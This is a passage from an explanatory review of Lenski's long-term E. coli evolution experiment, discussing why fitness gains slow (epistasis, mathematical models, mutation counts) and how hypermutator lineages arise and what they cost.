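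Ara+2 had accumulated only a few helpful mutations by generation 2,000, but these removed the benefit from nearly all the others. If the population had just been using up a fixed stock of improvements, the ones it had not yet adopted would still have been beneficial. Couce and colleagues think the reason is redundancy, since many of the helpful insertions fell in groups of genes that work together. They also explain why Khan and colleagues saw so little sign epistasis: selection had assembled those five mutations because they worked in combination.

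The experiment also shows that new improvements kept becoming available. Most of the insertions that helped at generation 2,000 did so only because of earlier mutations. But fewer insertions helped at that point than at the start, so the new ones did not fully replace those that had stopped helping.

Wünsche and colleagues addressed the same question by studying mutations that actually spread. They mixed versions of LTEE strains that differed only in a marker and tracked when helpful mutations changed the ratio between them. The average benefit fell sharply as the populations became fitter. Johnson, Reddy and Desai regard this as convincing evidence that adaptation slowed mainly because helpful mutations became weaker, not because there were fewer of the same strength.

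### Long-evolved yeast and a fungus

The trend is less regular in yeast that evolved for thousands of generations. Johnson and Desai put 91 insertion mutations into 144 clones from 12 populations, sampled over 8,000 to 10,000 generations. Six populations had evolved in a rich medium at 30 °C, and the mutations became more harmful on average as these populations adapted. In the other six, which had evolved in a defined medium at 37 °C, the average effect showed no consistent trend.

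These averages conceal large differences between individual mutations. In the rich medium, the effects of 33 of 77 mutations got worse as fitness rose and those of 9 got better. In the hot medium, 17 of 74 got worse and 13 got better. Most of the insertions were harmful to begin with. The few helpful ones became less helpful as fitness rose, as expected, and nearly all ended up neutral or harmful.

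Mutations from a single lineage can also be a biased sample, because selection has already removed those that combine badly. Bank (2022), in *Epistasis and Adaptation on Fitness Landscapes*, notes that mutations chosen because each helps the ancestor tend to interact more strongly than mutations that accumulated one after another in a lineage. *Genetic Adaptation to Growth Under Laboratory Conditions in Escherichia coli and Salmonella enterica* found positive epistasis in 9% of its rebuilt strains, negative epistasis in 34%, and no detectable epistasis in the rest. All the positive cases combined mutations from the same evolving strain.

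Schoustra, Hwang and colleagues (2016), in *Diminishing-returns epistasis among random beneficial mutations in a multicellular fungus*, avoided this bias. They collected faster-growing mutants of the mould *Aspergillus nidulans* that had arisen independently, then crossed pairs with similar benefits. They defined epistasis as the double mutant's gain in growth rate minus the sum of the two separate gains. Only three of 42 pairs from a rich medium, and none of 13 from a poor medium, had positive epistasis, and double mutants fell further short of the sum when the separate gains were larger.

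These figures probably understate the shortfall. Schoustra and colleagues measured colonies grown from a mixture of all the offspring of a cross, so if the double mutant was slow, a faster sibling usually determined the colony's growth rate. Correcting for a possible statistical artefact made the correlation between benefit and shortfall in the fungus slightly stronger. The artefact could arise because overestimating a mutation's separate benefit also raises the expected joint benefit, which makes the pair seem to fall further short.

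### Does fitness itself shrink the benefits?

Kryazhimskiy concluded that even mutations with apparently unrelated functions interact strongly, but only through their combined effect on fitness. Biologists call this global epistasis. On this view, a researcher can predict a mutation's benefit from the cell's fitness, without knowing which earlier mutations produced it. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, in which the benefit can also depend on some other simple trait. The burden of enzyme production in *Methylobacterium* would qualify. Benefits shrink there because the burden shrinks, and fitness only seems to be responsible because it rises at the same time.

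The alternative is that each mutation interacts with particular genes, and the overall trend is the sum of these interactions. Johnson, Reddy and Desai propose that a fit strain tends to owe its fitness partly to genes that happen to work well together. A new mutation that affects many of those genes is likely to disrupt some of the good combinations, and fitter strains have more of them to lose. Reddy and Desai (2021), in *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait*, derive the pattern mathematically from widespread interactions of this kind. The pattern may not require many interactions. Bakerlee and colleagues built 875 of the 1,024 possible combinations of ten yeast mutations, and their data show that roughly five to ten separate interactions can make a mutation's effect decline in a straight line as fitness rises.

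Johnson and Desai compared the two explanations in their long-evolved yeast. Background fitness alone explained on average 18% of the variation in a mutation's effect in the rich medium and 19% in the hot one. A model that let the effect jump when an unknown interacting mutation fixed in a population explained 54% and 41%. That model has more parameters, but even after a penalty for these, the best model for every mutation included such jumps. Adding background fitness to the jumps still improved the fit to the data as a whole. Separate interactions therefore seem to matter more than background fitness in these populations, though fitness, or something that rises with it, also seems to play some role.

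The answer affects whether adaptation can stop. Suppose a mutation raises fitness by 10% when W is 1.0 and by 5% when W is 1.3, and its benefit keeps falling linearly. It has no effect at a W of 1.6 and is harmful above that. If fitness governed every mutation in this way, improvement would end once a population had passed the last crossing point from benefit to harm. Ardell, Martsul and colleagues (2024), in *Environment-independent distribution of mutational effects emerges from microscopic epistasis*, measured about 100 insertions in 42 yeast strains and found that effects scaled with fitness in nearly the same way in six environments. The main difference between environments was the fitness at which most mutations switched from helpful to harmful. But if separate interactions are responsible, a new mutation can make others useful that weren't before, as happened in Ara+2. Crossing points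 measured today would then be of little use for predicting where a population will stop improving.

### Mutations outside the tests

Insertions usually destroy a gene's function, so the large surveys mostly measure how losing that function affects fitness. They largely miss small changes that refine a protein, which Couce and colleagues note have also been important in the LTEE. The rebuilt combinations include other kinds of mutation, but they cover only a few mutations, mostly from early in adaptation. Khan and colleagues' five were the first to fix in a population that has since evolved for tens of thousands more generations.

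Positive interactions are also well documented, some with large effects. Johnson and Desai point to mutations that create a function by putting a gene under the control of a different switch. One such mutation was more beneficial in fitter strains, and another, which let an LTEE population feed on citrate, depended on earlier mutations. They write that diminishing-returns epistasis "is not a rule" and attribute its prevalence to the many gene-breaking mutations that cluster in a few systems. They also suggest that mutations may spread more evenly across the cell's systems later in an experiment. If so, the early mutations that researchers have studied most would make later benefits seem to shrink faster than they do.

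## Mathematical models: what could cause the slowdown

The transplant experiments show that many mutations help less in fitter strains, but not whether these shrinking benefits would produce the particular fitness curve seen in the LTEE. To find out, theorists assume a rule for which mutations are available to a population, calculate how fast those mutations would spread, and compare the predicted fitness curve with the LTEE data. Several very different rules give nearly the same curve over 50,000 generations, but their predictions differ after that.

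### How shrinking benefits give a power law

Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski derived their power law from a model in which helpful mutations arise at a constant rate. The benefits follow an exponential distribution, so small ones are common and large ones are rare. The mean benefit is 1/α, and α grows each time a mutation fixes:

α(n+1) = α(n) × (1 + g·s)

Here n counts the mutations fixed so far, s is the expected benefit of the mutation that has just fixed, and g sets the strength of diminishing returns. If g is 6 and the first mutation to fix has a benefit of 0.1, α grows by a factor of 1.6. The mean benefit of the next mutations then falls to 1/1.6, or about 63%, of its previous value.

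The power law follows from this rule. When a mutation fixes, it multiplies fitness by (1 + s) and α by (1 + g·s). For small s, (1 + g·s) is approximately (1 + s)^g. After any number of fixations, α has therefore grown in proportion to W^g, and the mean benefit has shrunk in proportion to 1/W^g.

Smaller benefits slow a population in two ways. Each mutation that fixes adds less, and fewer mutations fix, because a new mutant's chance of surviving the daily transfers is roughly proportional to its benefit. The proportional gain per generation therefore falls with the square of the mean benefit, or as 1/W^(2g). As a differential equation, with k a constant, this is

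dW/dt = k·W / W^(2g)

and the solution that starts from W = 1 is

W = (1 + bt)^(1/(2g)), with b = 2gk.

This curve fitted the competition data, with its exponent a equal to 1/(2g). *Modelling and simulating Lenski's long-term evolution experiment* (Baake, González Casanova and colleagues, 2018) gives the fitted g as 5.2 for all twelve populations. At generation 50,000, when W is about 1.70, the mean benefit would be about 1/16 of its value in the ancestor, and the proportional gain per generation would be about 1/250 of its value in the ancestor.

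This derivation leaves out clonal interference, which the 2013 model includes. According to Baake and colleagues, clonal interference changes b but hardly affects the exponent. As benefits shrink, mutations that survive the transfers appear less often but also take longer to spread, in almost the same proportion, so the share lost to competition stays roughly constant. Their approximation also gives the same exponent for any distribution of benefits with a finite variance, so the distribution doesn't have to be exponential.

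However, the rule can't apply to each mutation separately because, as Good and Desai point out, a genome's fitness can't depend on the order in which its mutations arrived. Suppose mutation A adds 0.10 to the ancestor's fitness, on a scale where independent effects add up, and mutation B adds 0.02. If each benefit shrank with fitness in the way that best fits the LTEE, acquiring A first would give a total of 0.107 and acquiring B first would give 0.100, for the same genome. The only rule of this kind that avoids the contradiction is that benefits shrink linearly to zero at some maximum fitness. That rule gives the hyperbola, which fits the data badly. The power-law model can therefore describe only the available mutations as a whole, while the benefits of individual mutations grow or shrink less regularly.

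### A stock of improvements that runs out

Adaptation could also slow without any interaction between mutations. In the finite-sites model, a population gradually uses up a fixed set of possible improvements. An improvement can be a change at a single position in the DNA or the loss of a gene whose absence is beneficial. In the second case, any mutation that disables the gene has the same effect, and a second one adds nothing.

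Mutations with large benefits tend to fix first. If mutations fix one at a time, the chance that a beneficial mutation has not yet fixed after time t is e^(−cst), where s is its benefit and c is a constant. When a mutation with a 2% benefit has a 50% chance of remaining unfixed, one with an 8% benefit has a 6% chance. The average benefit of the remaining mutations therefore falls, which looks like diminishing returns even though no mutation's effect has changed.

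The shape of the fitness curve depends on the sizes of the improvements in the initial stock. If the benefits follow an exponential distribution, fitness levels off much more sharply than in the LTEE. A logarithmic curve requires small improvements to be far more common. Except among the very largest, improvements with half the benefit must be about four times as common, down to some minimum size. Good and Desai fitted this version to the LTEE.

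### Faster bacteria have shorter days

The experiment's design may cause part of the slowdown. *An individual-based model for the Lenski experiment* (González Casanova, Kurt and colleagues, 2015) assumes that every successful mutation adds the same amount to cells' division rate, whatever other mutations they carry. But growth stops each day when the glucose runs out, and faster cells use it up sooner.

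Suppose the ancestor takes six hours to grow 100-fold, and an evolved strain that divides twice as fast takes three. A mutation that raises the division rate by a tenth of the ancestor's rate has six hours to act in the ancestor but only three in the evolved strain, so over one day the ratio of mutants to other cells rises by 58% in the ancestor and by 26% in the evolved strain. Baake and colleagues call this the runtime effect.

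A mutant with a smaller daily advantage is less likely to survive the transfers. Successful mutations therefore arrive at a rate proportional to 1/W, and since each adds the same amount, W rises as the square root of time. González Casanova and colleagues proved this for very large populations in which helpful mutations are rare enough to fix one at a time. This is the same power law with g = 1, so a power law alone is not evidence of epistasis.

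The runtime effect is much too weak to explain the slowdown in the LTEE, though. A square-root curve that reaches 1.70 at generation 50,000 would reach only 1.09 at generation 5,000, where the fitted power law gives 1.37. Baake and colleagues therefore combined the runtime effect with diminishing returns. The runtime effect contributes 1 to their fitted g of 5.2, and epistasis contributes the other 4.2. By the time W reaches 1.7, the runtime effect alone would have cut the gain in W per day to 59% of its starting value, whereas on the fitted curve it falls to less than 1%.

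This division depends on how independence is defined. Baake and colleagues treat mutations as independent if their effects on the division rate add up, and they criticise Good and Desai, among others, for overlooking the curvature that remains in that case. They also note that the runtime effect would disappear if the laboratory transferred the cells at a fixed time each day, before the glucose ran out.

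### Many random interactions

Reddy and Desai start with a large number of interactions between genes, without assuming that benefits shrink. In their simplest case, each interaction either adds one unit to fitness or subtracts one. Suppose a genome has 60 helpful interactions and 40 harmful ones, which puts it 20 units above an average genome. A mutation in a gene that takes part in a tenth of these interactions reverses, on average, six helpful ones and four harmful ones. Fitness falls by 12 units and rises by 8, a net loss of 4. In a fitter genome with 80 helpful interactions and 20 harmful ones, the same mutation reverses, on average, eight helpful ones and two harmful ones, a net loss of 12.

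The average effect of a mutation therefore falls in a straight line as fitness rises, and the slope is steeper for genes that take part in more interactions. Individual mutations vary around this average because some genes happen to be involved in more harmful interactions than expected. In a fit population, the helpful mutations are in these genes. The theory also predicts that mutations with steeper slopes will have effects that vary more. Reddy and Desai tested this using Milo Johnson and colleagues' measurements of 91 insertions in about 145 crossed yeast strains. The prediction explained 42% of the differences in how much the mutations' effects varied.

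How fitness changes in the long run depends on how the interactions are distributed among genes. If every gene takes part in the same share of them, helpful mutations become exponentially rarer as fitness rises, and fitness soon reaches a plateau. If the shares vary widely, as they seem to in yeast, the supply of helpful mutations lasts much longer. A mutation in a highly connected gene usually disrupts too much, and one in a barely connected gene brings too little benefit to spread, but there are always some genes in between. Fitness, measured from the average genome, then rises as the fifth root of time, so it grows by a factor of about 1.6 with each tenfold increase in time. The formula assumes a very large number of genes, because a finite genome has a best possible version, beyond which fitness cannot rise.

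The model also predicts that the number of fixed mutations grows as time to the power 2/5, or about 2.5-fold for every tenfold increase in time. In the LTEE, mutations have accumulated at a much steadier rate. Reddy and Desai suggest that clonal interference, which their calculation leaves out, may explain the difference.

### Rugged landscapes

In the most rugged landscape possible, each genome's fitness is drawn at random, so it gives no information about the fitness of neighbouring genomes. When Good and Desai drew the values from an exponential distribution, fitter genomes had fewer improvements available, but these were as large on average as those available to less fit genomes. In this model, fitness rises as the logarithm of time.

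On less extreme landscapes, a population stuck on a low peak may still escape by stochastic tunnelling. A cell with a slightly harmful mutation acquires a second mutation that more than makes up for the first before its lineage dies out. The population then moves to a higher slope without the harmful type taking over. Guo, Vucelja and Amir (2019) showed in *Stochastic tunneling across fitness valleys* that this process can also make fitness rise as the logarithm of time. Adaptation can therefore continue after a population reaches a peak, though further gains can be very slow.

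*How microscopic epistasis and clonal interference shape the fitness trajectory* (Boffi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) simulates the climb to a peak in more detail. It adapts a model of spin glasses, disordered magnets in which neighbouring atoms push one another in conflicting directions. The simulated genome has 1,000 genes, each with two possible states. Each gene has a random effect of its own and interacts randomly with about 5% of the others. Every simulated day, the population grows from one million to 100 million cells and is then diluted, much as in the LTEE.

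Fitness in these simulations approached a fixed maximum, and the remaining gap shrank as 1/(1 + at)^c. The curve would be the hyperbola if c were 1. When mutations fixed one at a time, c was about 2 without interactions between mutations and about 0.5 when fitness depended entirely on those interactions. With c at 0.5, the total elapsed time must eventually quadruple for the gap to halve.

Interactions between mutations slow the rise in fitness partly by making some harmful mutations helpful. Each mutation that fixes changes the effects of others slightly and at random. After long adaptation, many possible mutations are slightly harmful, and these changes make some of them slightly helpful. With stronger interactions, populations therefore fixed more mutations on the way to the peak, but each took them a smaller part of the way. The newly helpful mutations did not keep fitness rising indefinitely.

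Boffi and colleagues conclude that adaptation on a fitness landscape with random pairwise interactions can't produce a curve as slow as the LTEE's, even with clonal interference. They suggest that real interactions may be more structured. In their model, all genes have roughly similar numbers of interactions, much like the even distribution that leads to a plateau in Reddy and Desai's theory.

The simulations are also evidence against the assumption that current fitness determines which improvements remain. Populations with higher mutation rates reached a given fitness through fewer but more beneficial mutations, and the improvements still available to them were smaller on average. A rule fitted to populations with one mutation rate may therefore fail for populations with another.

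### What mutation counts rule out

Good and Desai tested several of these explanations against the average fitness of six LTEE populations. The finite-sites model, the completely random landscape and Wiser's diminishing-returns model all reproduced the fitness curve. Good and Desai could barely distinguish them using the fitness data alone, so they also tested them against the number of mutations that had accumulated over time.

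The mutation counts come from 22 sequenced clones. By generation 40,000, a clone differed from the ancestor by about 60 mutations on average. Roughly half of these had accumulated after generation 10,000, when fitness was already rising much more slowly. Given the estimated mutation rate, fewer than 30 of the 60 should have been neutral, so most were probably beneficial.

| Model | How helpful mutations accumulate | Agreement with the counts | Fitness in the long run |
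|---|---|---|---|
| Finite stock, all improvements equally easy to hit | Almost a straight line | Poor | Reaches a maximum |
| Completely random landscape | As the logarithm of time | Poor | Slows for ever |
| Wiser's diminishing returns | As the square root of time | Approximate, if very large benefits are excluded | Slows for ever |
| Two epochs | A straight line after generation 10,000 | Good | Rises steadily while the second epoch lasts |

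The finite-sites model fails because it predicts that mutations fix at an almost constant rate. In the model, helpful mutations fix at a rate proportional to the total benefit of those that haven't yet fixed. For fitness to still be rising at generation 50,000, most of those mutations must remain, so the rate should barely have fallen. Only about a quarter of the mutations present at generation 40,000 should then have fixed by generation 10,000, but about half had. Adding neutral mutations doesn't help because they also accumulate at a constant rate.

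The completely random landscape instead produces too few mutations. With the values fitted to the fitness curve, its formula gives fewer than seven helpful mutations by generation 40,000. Even with 30 neutral ones, the total would be well below 60.

A model with diminishing returns came closer to matching the data. However, its original version required more than a quarter of all single-letter changes to the DNA to improve fitness by over 1%, which Good and Desai call wildly unrealistic. The required share became more plausible when they excluded mutations with benefits more than four times the mean. This version still predicted too few mutations early in the experiment and too many later, but the errors were too small to reject it.

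Baake and colleagues' model may also produce too few mutations. Their simulations with exponentially distributed benefits followed the fitness curve almost perfectly, but a faster approximation with the same settings fixed an average of only 19 helpful mutations. Sequencing had found 60 to 110 mutations of all kinds by generation 50,000. The model also required the first fixed mutation to have an average benefit of about 15%, while the reported value is 10%.

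Good and Desai also looked for diminishing returns within a single lineage. If diminishing returns cause the slowdown, each mutation that fixes should tend to bring a smaller gain than the one before. Khan and colleagues had rebuilt the first five mutations in Ara−1, and the gains from these showed no such decline, but five mutations are too few to be conclusive.

Their alternative divides the experiment into two epochs. During the first 10,000 generations, unspecified interactions produce a burst of rapid but slowing adaptation. After that, the distribution of fitness effects stays constant. This model explains the combined data about as well as the surviving version of diminishing returns. It fits the fitness data slightly worse, but that difference disappears if the comparison covers only the last 35,000 generations.

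In the second epoch, about 1.1 mutations fix per 1,000 generations, and a typical beneficial one raises fitness by 0.1% to 0.2%. Most competition assays can't detect benefits this small, but selection can still act on them in a population of millions. The estimates also imply that tens of these mutations arise in each flask every generation. Many lineages compete at once, and a mutation can remain at an intermediate frequency for thousands of generations before it spreads. A population may therefore be changing constantly even when its fitness curve is nearly flat. Good and Desai suggest that diminishing returns may be so prominent in other experiments because those experiments are short.

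The evidence for two epochs is limited. All the clones from the first 20,000 generations came from Ara−1, which is not one of the six populations in the fitness average. The model does not cover the first 10,000 generations, which contain most of the slowdown. Good and Desai describe their estimates as "merely consistent with the available data", and researchers have since obtained far more data by sequencing whole populations.

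Even perfect counts of mutations might not show whether fitness has a limit. The finite-sites model failed partly because Good and Desai assumed that every improvement was equally likely to arise by mutation. If improvements are instead more likely to arise in proportion to their benefit, a finite stock of them can produce the same fitness curve and mutation counts as diminishing returns, at least when mutations fix one at a time. The population eventually runs out of improvements only if the stock is finite.

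To tell these two apart, researchers would have to measure which benefits are still available in late strains. The turnover of helpful insertions in Ara+2 is already evidence against a stock without interactions. But it doesn't guarantee endless improvement, because new improvements also kept appearing in the spin-glass simulations, and those populations eventually reached a peak.

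## Genome sequences: continued change and the rise of hypermutators

A competition assay measures the combined effect of all the mutations in a cell, so it can't show how many there are or whether new ones are still spreading. Biologists who sequenced the LTEE's bacteria found that helpful mutations kept spreading long after fitness gains had become small. They also found that six of the twelve populations had acquired mutation rates about 100 times the ancestor's. Those populations provide a natural test of whether more mutations would keep fitness gains from slowing.

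### A steady count in one flask

Barrick, Yu and colleagues (2009), in *Genome evolution and adaptation in a long-term experiment with Escherichia coli*, sequenced one clone, meaning the descendants of a single cell, from each of six time points in the population Ara−1. The clones from generations 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 had 6, 15, 28, 36 and 45 mutations. Excluding mutations on side branches that later died out, there were 22 by generation 10,000 and 43 by generation 20,000, so mutations accumulated at a nearly constant rate. Fitness, W, did not. On the power law fitted to the twelve populations, it rises by about 0.46 in the first 10,000 generations and by only about 0.10 in the next 10,000.

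Biologists usually interpret a steady rise in the number of mutations as a sign that they are neutral, meaning they neither help nor harm. In theory, neutral mutations accumulate at the same rate as they arise, whatever the population size. A few helpful mutations might therefore have produced the early rise in fitness, and most of the later mutations might have been neutral.

The kinds of mutation in Ara−1 make this unlikely. Most of the building blocks of proteins can be encoded in more than one way, so about a fifth of possible single-letter changes in this genome are synonymous, meaning that they leave the protein unchanged. Such changes are mostly neutral and should be common if chance is responsible. But all 26 single-letter changes that Barrick and colleagues found inside genes altered a protein, which had a 0.07% probability of happening by chance.

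Many of the genes that had mutated in Ara−1 had also mutated in other populations. Only about 1% of the bacterium's 4,000 or so genes had changed in Ara−1, so populations accumulating mutations at random would rarely overlap. Barrick and colleagues had data on 14 of these genes or regions from the other eleven populations. Three had mutated in all eleven, nine in some, and two in none. Researchers had also built strains to test nine of the mutated genes or regions separately. Eight of the changes raised fitness, by 0.4% to 13.3%. In an earlier study, none of 26 random insertions had given a significant advantage in the same medium. The ninth change lowered fitness by 9.7% in the ancestor, so it had either spread alongside a beneficial mutation or needed other mutations to be useful.

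Most of the mutations were therefore helpful, which made the steady rise in the mutation count harder to explain. If benefits shrink or helpful mutations become rarer, fixations should happen less often, so the count should rise more slowly, as fitness does.

Barrick and colleagues suggest that clonal interference hid the effect. Mutations with small benefits are far more common than those with large benefits, but they lose out while the more beneficial mutations are spreading. Once those have fixed, many mutations with small benefits can succeed. Some early mutations also affected systems that control many genes at once, such as DNA coiling and the response to starvation. These mutations helped overall but probably had harmful side effects, and later mutations could bring small gains by correcting those side effects.

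### All twelve populations

Seven years later, *Tempo and mode of genome evolution in a 50,000-generation experiment* (Tenaillon et al., 2016) extended the count to 50,000 generations by sequencing 264 genomes, two from each population at each of 11 time points. Over this longer period, the count rose more slowly with time in populations with the ancestral mutation rate. It fitted a model in which neutral mutations accumulate at a constant rate and helpful ones accumulate as the square root of time, as the 2013 diminishing-returns model predicts. Most mutations that fixed were helpful, although the helpful share fell as fitness rose.

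To check this, Tenaillon and colleagues compared the LTEE with mutation-accumulation lines. *Genome dynamics during experimental evolution* (Barrick and Lenski, 2013) describes these as populations that researchers repeatedly cut to one or a few breeding individuals, so that selection removes almost nothing except lethal mutations. The lines show roughly what a genome accumulates by chance. Compared with them, the LTEE genomes had an excess of protein-changing mutations, changes between genes, and insertions and deletions. In the populations with ordinary mutation rates, half of the protein-changing mutations fell in 57 genes that make up about 2% of the coding DNA.

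The two fitted curves together give a rough idea of how adaptation slowed. On the square-root curve, a population gains 24% as many helpful mutations between generations 40,000 and 50,000 as in its first 10,000 generations. On the fitted power law, ln W increases about 6% as much in the later period as in the earlier one. Helpful mutations therefore spread about a quarter as often in the later period, and each added about a quarter as much to ln W. Both curves come from the same theory, so this calculation doesn't test that theory, but it shows how a population can keep changing while hardly improving.

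Clones give only snapshots of this process. In *The dynamics of molecular evolution over 60,000 generations*, Good and colleagues (2017) sequenced mixed samples of each whole population every 500 generations, about 120 samples per population. A mixed sample shows what share of the cells carries each mutation, so they could watch mutations rise, compete and disappear. In a population this large, a neutral mutation would need millions of generations to reach fixation by drift alone. A mutation that becomes common within a few thousand generations must therefore be helpful or be hitchhiking with one that is. To separate the two, they looked for genes that had mutated in several populations more often than chance would predict.

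The genome sequences showed signs of rapid adaptation throughout the 60,000 generations. Several lineages with different helpful mutations usually competed at once, and in most populations two types of cell coexisted for long periods while both continued to evolve. The genes under selection also changed over time, because earlier mutations altered the value of later ones. Likewise, in the insertion experiments in Ara+2, most of the insertions that were helpful at generation 2,000 had not been helpful in the ancestor. All of the populations were still adapting after 61,500 generations. The review *Microbial Experimental Evolution* notes that an evolutionary biologist twenty years earlier might have expected them to reach their best possible fitness within a few thousand generations.

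However, a sequence can show that selection favoured a mutation without showing how much it raised fitness. A population could keep fixing beneficial mutations for a very long time while their benefits shrank towards zero, or while some of them only repaired damage from earlier mutations. The sequences therefore rule out the possibility that adaptation has stopped, but not that fitness has a limit.

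The genome sequences also suggest why Ara+1, the least fit population, had nearly stalled by generation 60,000. Bacterial genomes contain insertion sequences, short pieces of DNA that can copy themselves into new positions and disrupt genes. In *Insertion-sequence-mediated mutations both promote and constrain evolvability*, Consuegra, Gaffé and colleagues (2021) found that these caused about 35% of the common mutations in populations with the ancestral rate of point mutations, which change a single letter of DNA. In Ara+1, an insertion sequence called IS150 multiplied about eightfold, at first because some early insertions were helpful. Consuegra and colleagues suspect that the insertions prevented some further improvements. This is plausible because a cell can rarely restore a gene once it has lost part of it, but evidence from one population isn't enough to establish the cause.

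### How a broken repair gene spreads

A hypermutator is a lineage whose mutation rate has risen greatly, usually because its DNA repair is broken. Sniegowski, Gerrish and Lenski reported the first hypermutators in the LTEE in 1997. In lecture slides, Sniegowski (2017) says they appeared in three populations, at generations 2,500, 3,000 and 8,500, and had mutation rates about 100 times the ancestor's. Three more populations had become hypermutators by generation 50,000. Four of the six have faults in mismatch repair, which corrects wrongly paired letters after a cell copies its DNA. The other two have a broken *mutT* gene, whose enzyme normally destroys a chemically damaged DNA letter before the cell can build it into the genome.

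Ara−1 is one of the two *mutT* populations. Barrick and colleagues dated its *mutT* mutation by testing three clones from frozen samples at each of a series of time points. None had the broken gene at generation 26,000, one had it at 26,500, two at 27,000, and all three from 29,000 onwards. A clone from generation 40,000 had 653 mutations, compared with 45 at generation 20,000. Of its new single-letter changes, 92% were of the type that a broken *mutT* causes. It had 83 synonymous changes, slightly more than the 72 that random mutation would produce, so most of the new mutations were probably neutral. The number of mutations is therefore no longer a useful guide to adaptation once a population has become a hypermutator.

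A broken repair gene has no direct benefit, so it spreads only when it is inherited along with beneficial mutations in the same genome. The LTEE's *Changing Mutation Rates* uses rough figures to explain how this happens. The ancestor has about 0.0005 new point mutations per genome per generation. A hypermutator has about 0.05, so about 95% of its daughter cells still have no new mutation. But harmful mutations far outnumber helpful ones, and they lower the hypermutator's average fitness by about 1%.

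Selection therefore keeps removing hypermutators, while new ones keep arising because a break in any of about a dozen large genes can produce one. This happens between once in 100,000 and once in a million cell divisions. The two processes balance when hypermutators make up between 0.01% and 0.1% of cells, which is that rate divided by their 1% fitness disadvantage.

When hypermutators make up 0.05% of the population, or one cell in 2,000, their combined chance of producing the next successful helpful mutation is about 5%, because each is 100 times as likely as a normal cell to produce it. If one does, its broken repair gene hitchhikes to fixation with the helpful mutation. With a 5% chance at each selective sweep, it is slightly more likely than not that a hypermutator will have produced the successful mutation in at least one of 14 sweeps.

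Once established, hypermutators are hard to displace. At 1% of the population, they have an even chance of producing the next lineage to take over, and at 50% the odds are 100 to one in their favour. They keep this advantage only while the available beneficial mutations are large enough to outweigh the harmful ones they also produce.

Mutation rates also changed in smaller ways. *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Maddamsetti and Grant, 2020) used the data from Good and colleagues and found that each of the twelve populations had evolved its own rates of point mutations, small insertions and deletions, and jumps by mobile DNA. Some of the mutations responsible had raised these rates and others had lowered them. The supply of genetic variation therefore changed during the experiment, although most models of the fitness curve treat it as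 constant.

### Why a hundredfold rate brings a small gain

Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski found that, at 28 of 31 time points, populations that had become hypermutators early were fitter than those that had kept the ancestral mutation rate. The 31 results are not independent, because a population that is ahead at one point usually stays ahead for some time. The comparison also covers only a few populations, but it is the best evidence from the LTEE itself that extra mutations speed up adaptation. The gain was modest, and Couce, Caudwell and colleagues (2017) called it a "slight acceleration" in *Mutator genomes decay, despite sustained fitness gains, in a long-term experiment*.

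The main reason is that a helpful mutation takes time to spread, and a higher mutation rate doesn't shorten that time. Suppose a population waits 50 generations on average for a mutant that has a selection coefficient of 0.10 and survives the transfers. The mutant's descendants then need about 160 generations to make up half the population, so each step takes 210 generations. Raising the mutation rate 100-fold cuts the wait to half a generation but leaves the 160 generations unchanged, so the population adapts only 1.3 times as fast.

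With so many mutants arising, several beneficial ones also spread at the same time, and clonal interference eliminates all but one lineage. The extra mutations still help somewhat, because a lineage that beats more competitors tends to have a larger benefit, and a spreading lineage is more likely to pick up a second beneficial mutation. But these gains grow much more slowly than the mutation rate. By Good and Desai's estimates, even the ordinary LTEE populations probably produce tens of beneficial mutations per generation, so they were already losing most of them before any repair gene broke.

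In *Diminishing Returns from Mutation Supply Rate in Asexual Populations* (1999), de Visser and colleagues tested whether a higher mutation rate speeds up adaptation. They let *E. coli* strains with normal and raised mutation rates evolve in large and small populations, starting either from the LTEE's ancestor or from a strain that had already adapted to the medium. The higher rate sped up adaptation only in populations that were small or already well adapted. In large populations of poorly adapted bacteria, beneficial mutations were already so common that adding more made little difference.

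The result for well-adapted strains matters for the later LTEE. As the best mutations become scarcer, populations go longer without one, so a hypermutator's advantage in producing them should grow. But each of those mutations also raises fitness less, so the constant fitness loss from harmful mutations matters relatively more.

### The cost of extra mutations

Wielgoss, Barrick, Tenaillon and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population*, followed that shift in Ara−1. They dated the changes using synonymous mutations, which accumulate at a rate set almost entirely by the mutation rate. The broken *mutT* gene had raised the point-mutation rate about 150-fold. Later, mutations in *mutY*, another gene that deals with damaged DNA letters, lowered the rate by 40% to 60% in two separate lineages. The fitness cost of harmful mutations, called the genetic load, fell from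 about 1% to about 0.5%.

Helpful mutations in the experiment's first months gave benefits of about 10%, but Good and Desai estimated that the typical one after generation 10,000 gave only 0.1% to 0.2% in populations with normal mutation rates. If benefits in Ara−1 were similar, the 0.5% advantage from halving its mutation rate was larger than that of most helpful mutations still available to it. A return to the ancestral rate would have added about another 0.5%. But according to the LTEE website, a partial reduction can win because a lineage with half the hypermutator's rate still produces about 50 times as many helpful mutations as one with the ancestral rate.

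Mutation rates can also fall for other reasons. *Normal Mutation Rate Variants Arise in a Mutator (Mut S) Escherichia coli* describes a strain from a patient that had lost the repair gene *mutS*. Some of its descendants had nearly normal mutation rates and were fitter than their ancestor. One proposed explanation is that a permanent change to oxygen-based metabolism may have raised fitness and lowered the mutation rate as a side effect. The case for selection favoring a lower mutation rate is stronger in Ara−1 because the rate fell independently in two lineages through changes to the same repair gene.

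Other kinds of harm build up that a competition assay does not detect. Couce and colleagues asked how well selection had protected the genomes of the LTEE's hypermutators. They compared single-letter changes in three groups of *E. coli*: two natural strains that had been diverging for more than 20 million years, hypermutable mutation-accumulation lines, and the six hypermutator populations. They estimated the harm from each protein change by checking whether related proteins in other organisms tolerate it.

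In the natural strains, selection had removed most harmful changes, and among the types of mutation compared, a synonymous change was 16.6 times as likely to be present as a protein-changing one. The mutation-accumulation lines showed no sign of selection. In the LTEE's hypermutators, selection had a detectable effect, but a much weaker one than the faulty repair system, which determined the letters that changed most often. The genomes were decaying even though fitness was still rising. Couce and colleagues attribute this to the lack of sex. When a strongly helpful mutation spreads through the whole population, every slightly harmful mutation in the same genome spreads with it, and the lineage still gains overall.

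Many of these mutations do little harm in the flask because they damage abilities the bacteria don't need there. *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution* found that hypermutators had lost much of their ability to grow on other food sources, despite living in large populations. W doesn't capture this loss because it is measured only in the LTEE's own medium. A lineage can therefore improve steadily at one task while becoming less able to survive a change in its environment.

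### When the rate is too high

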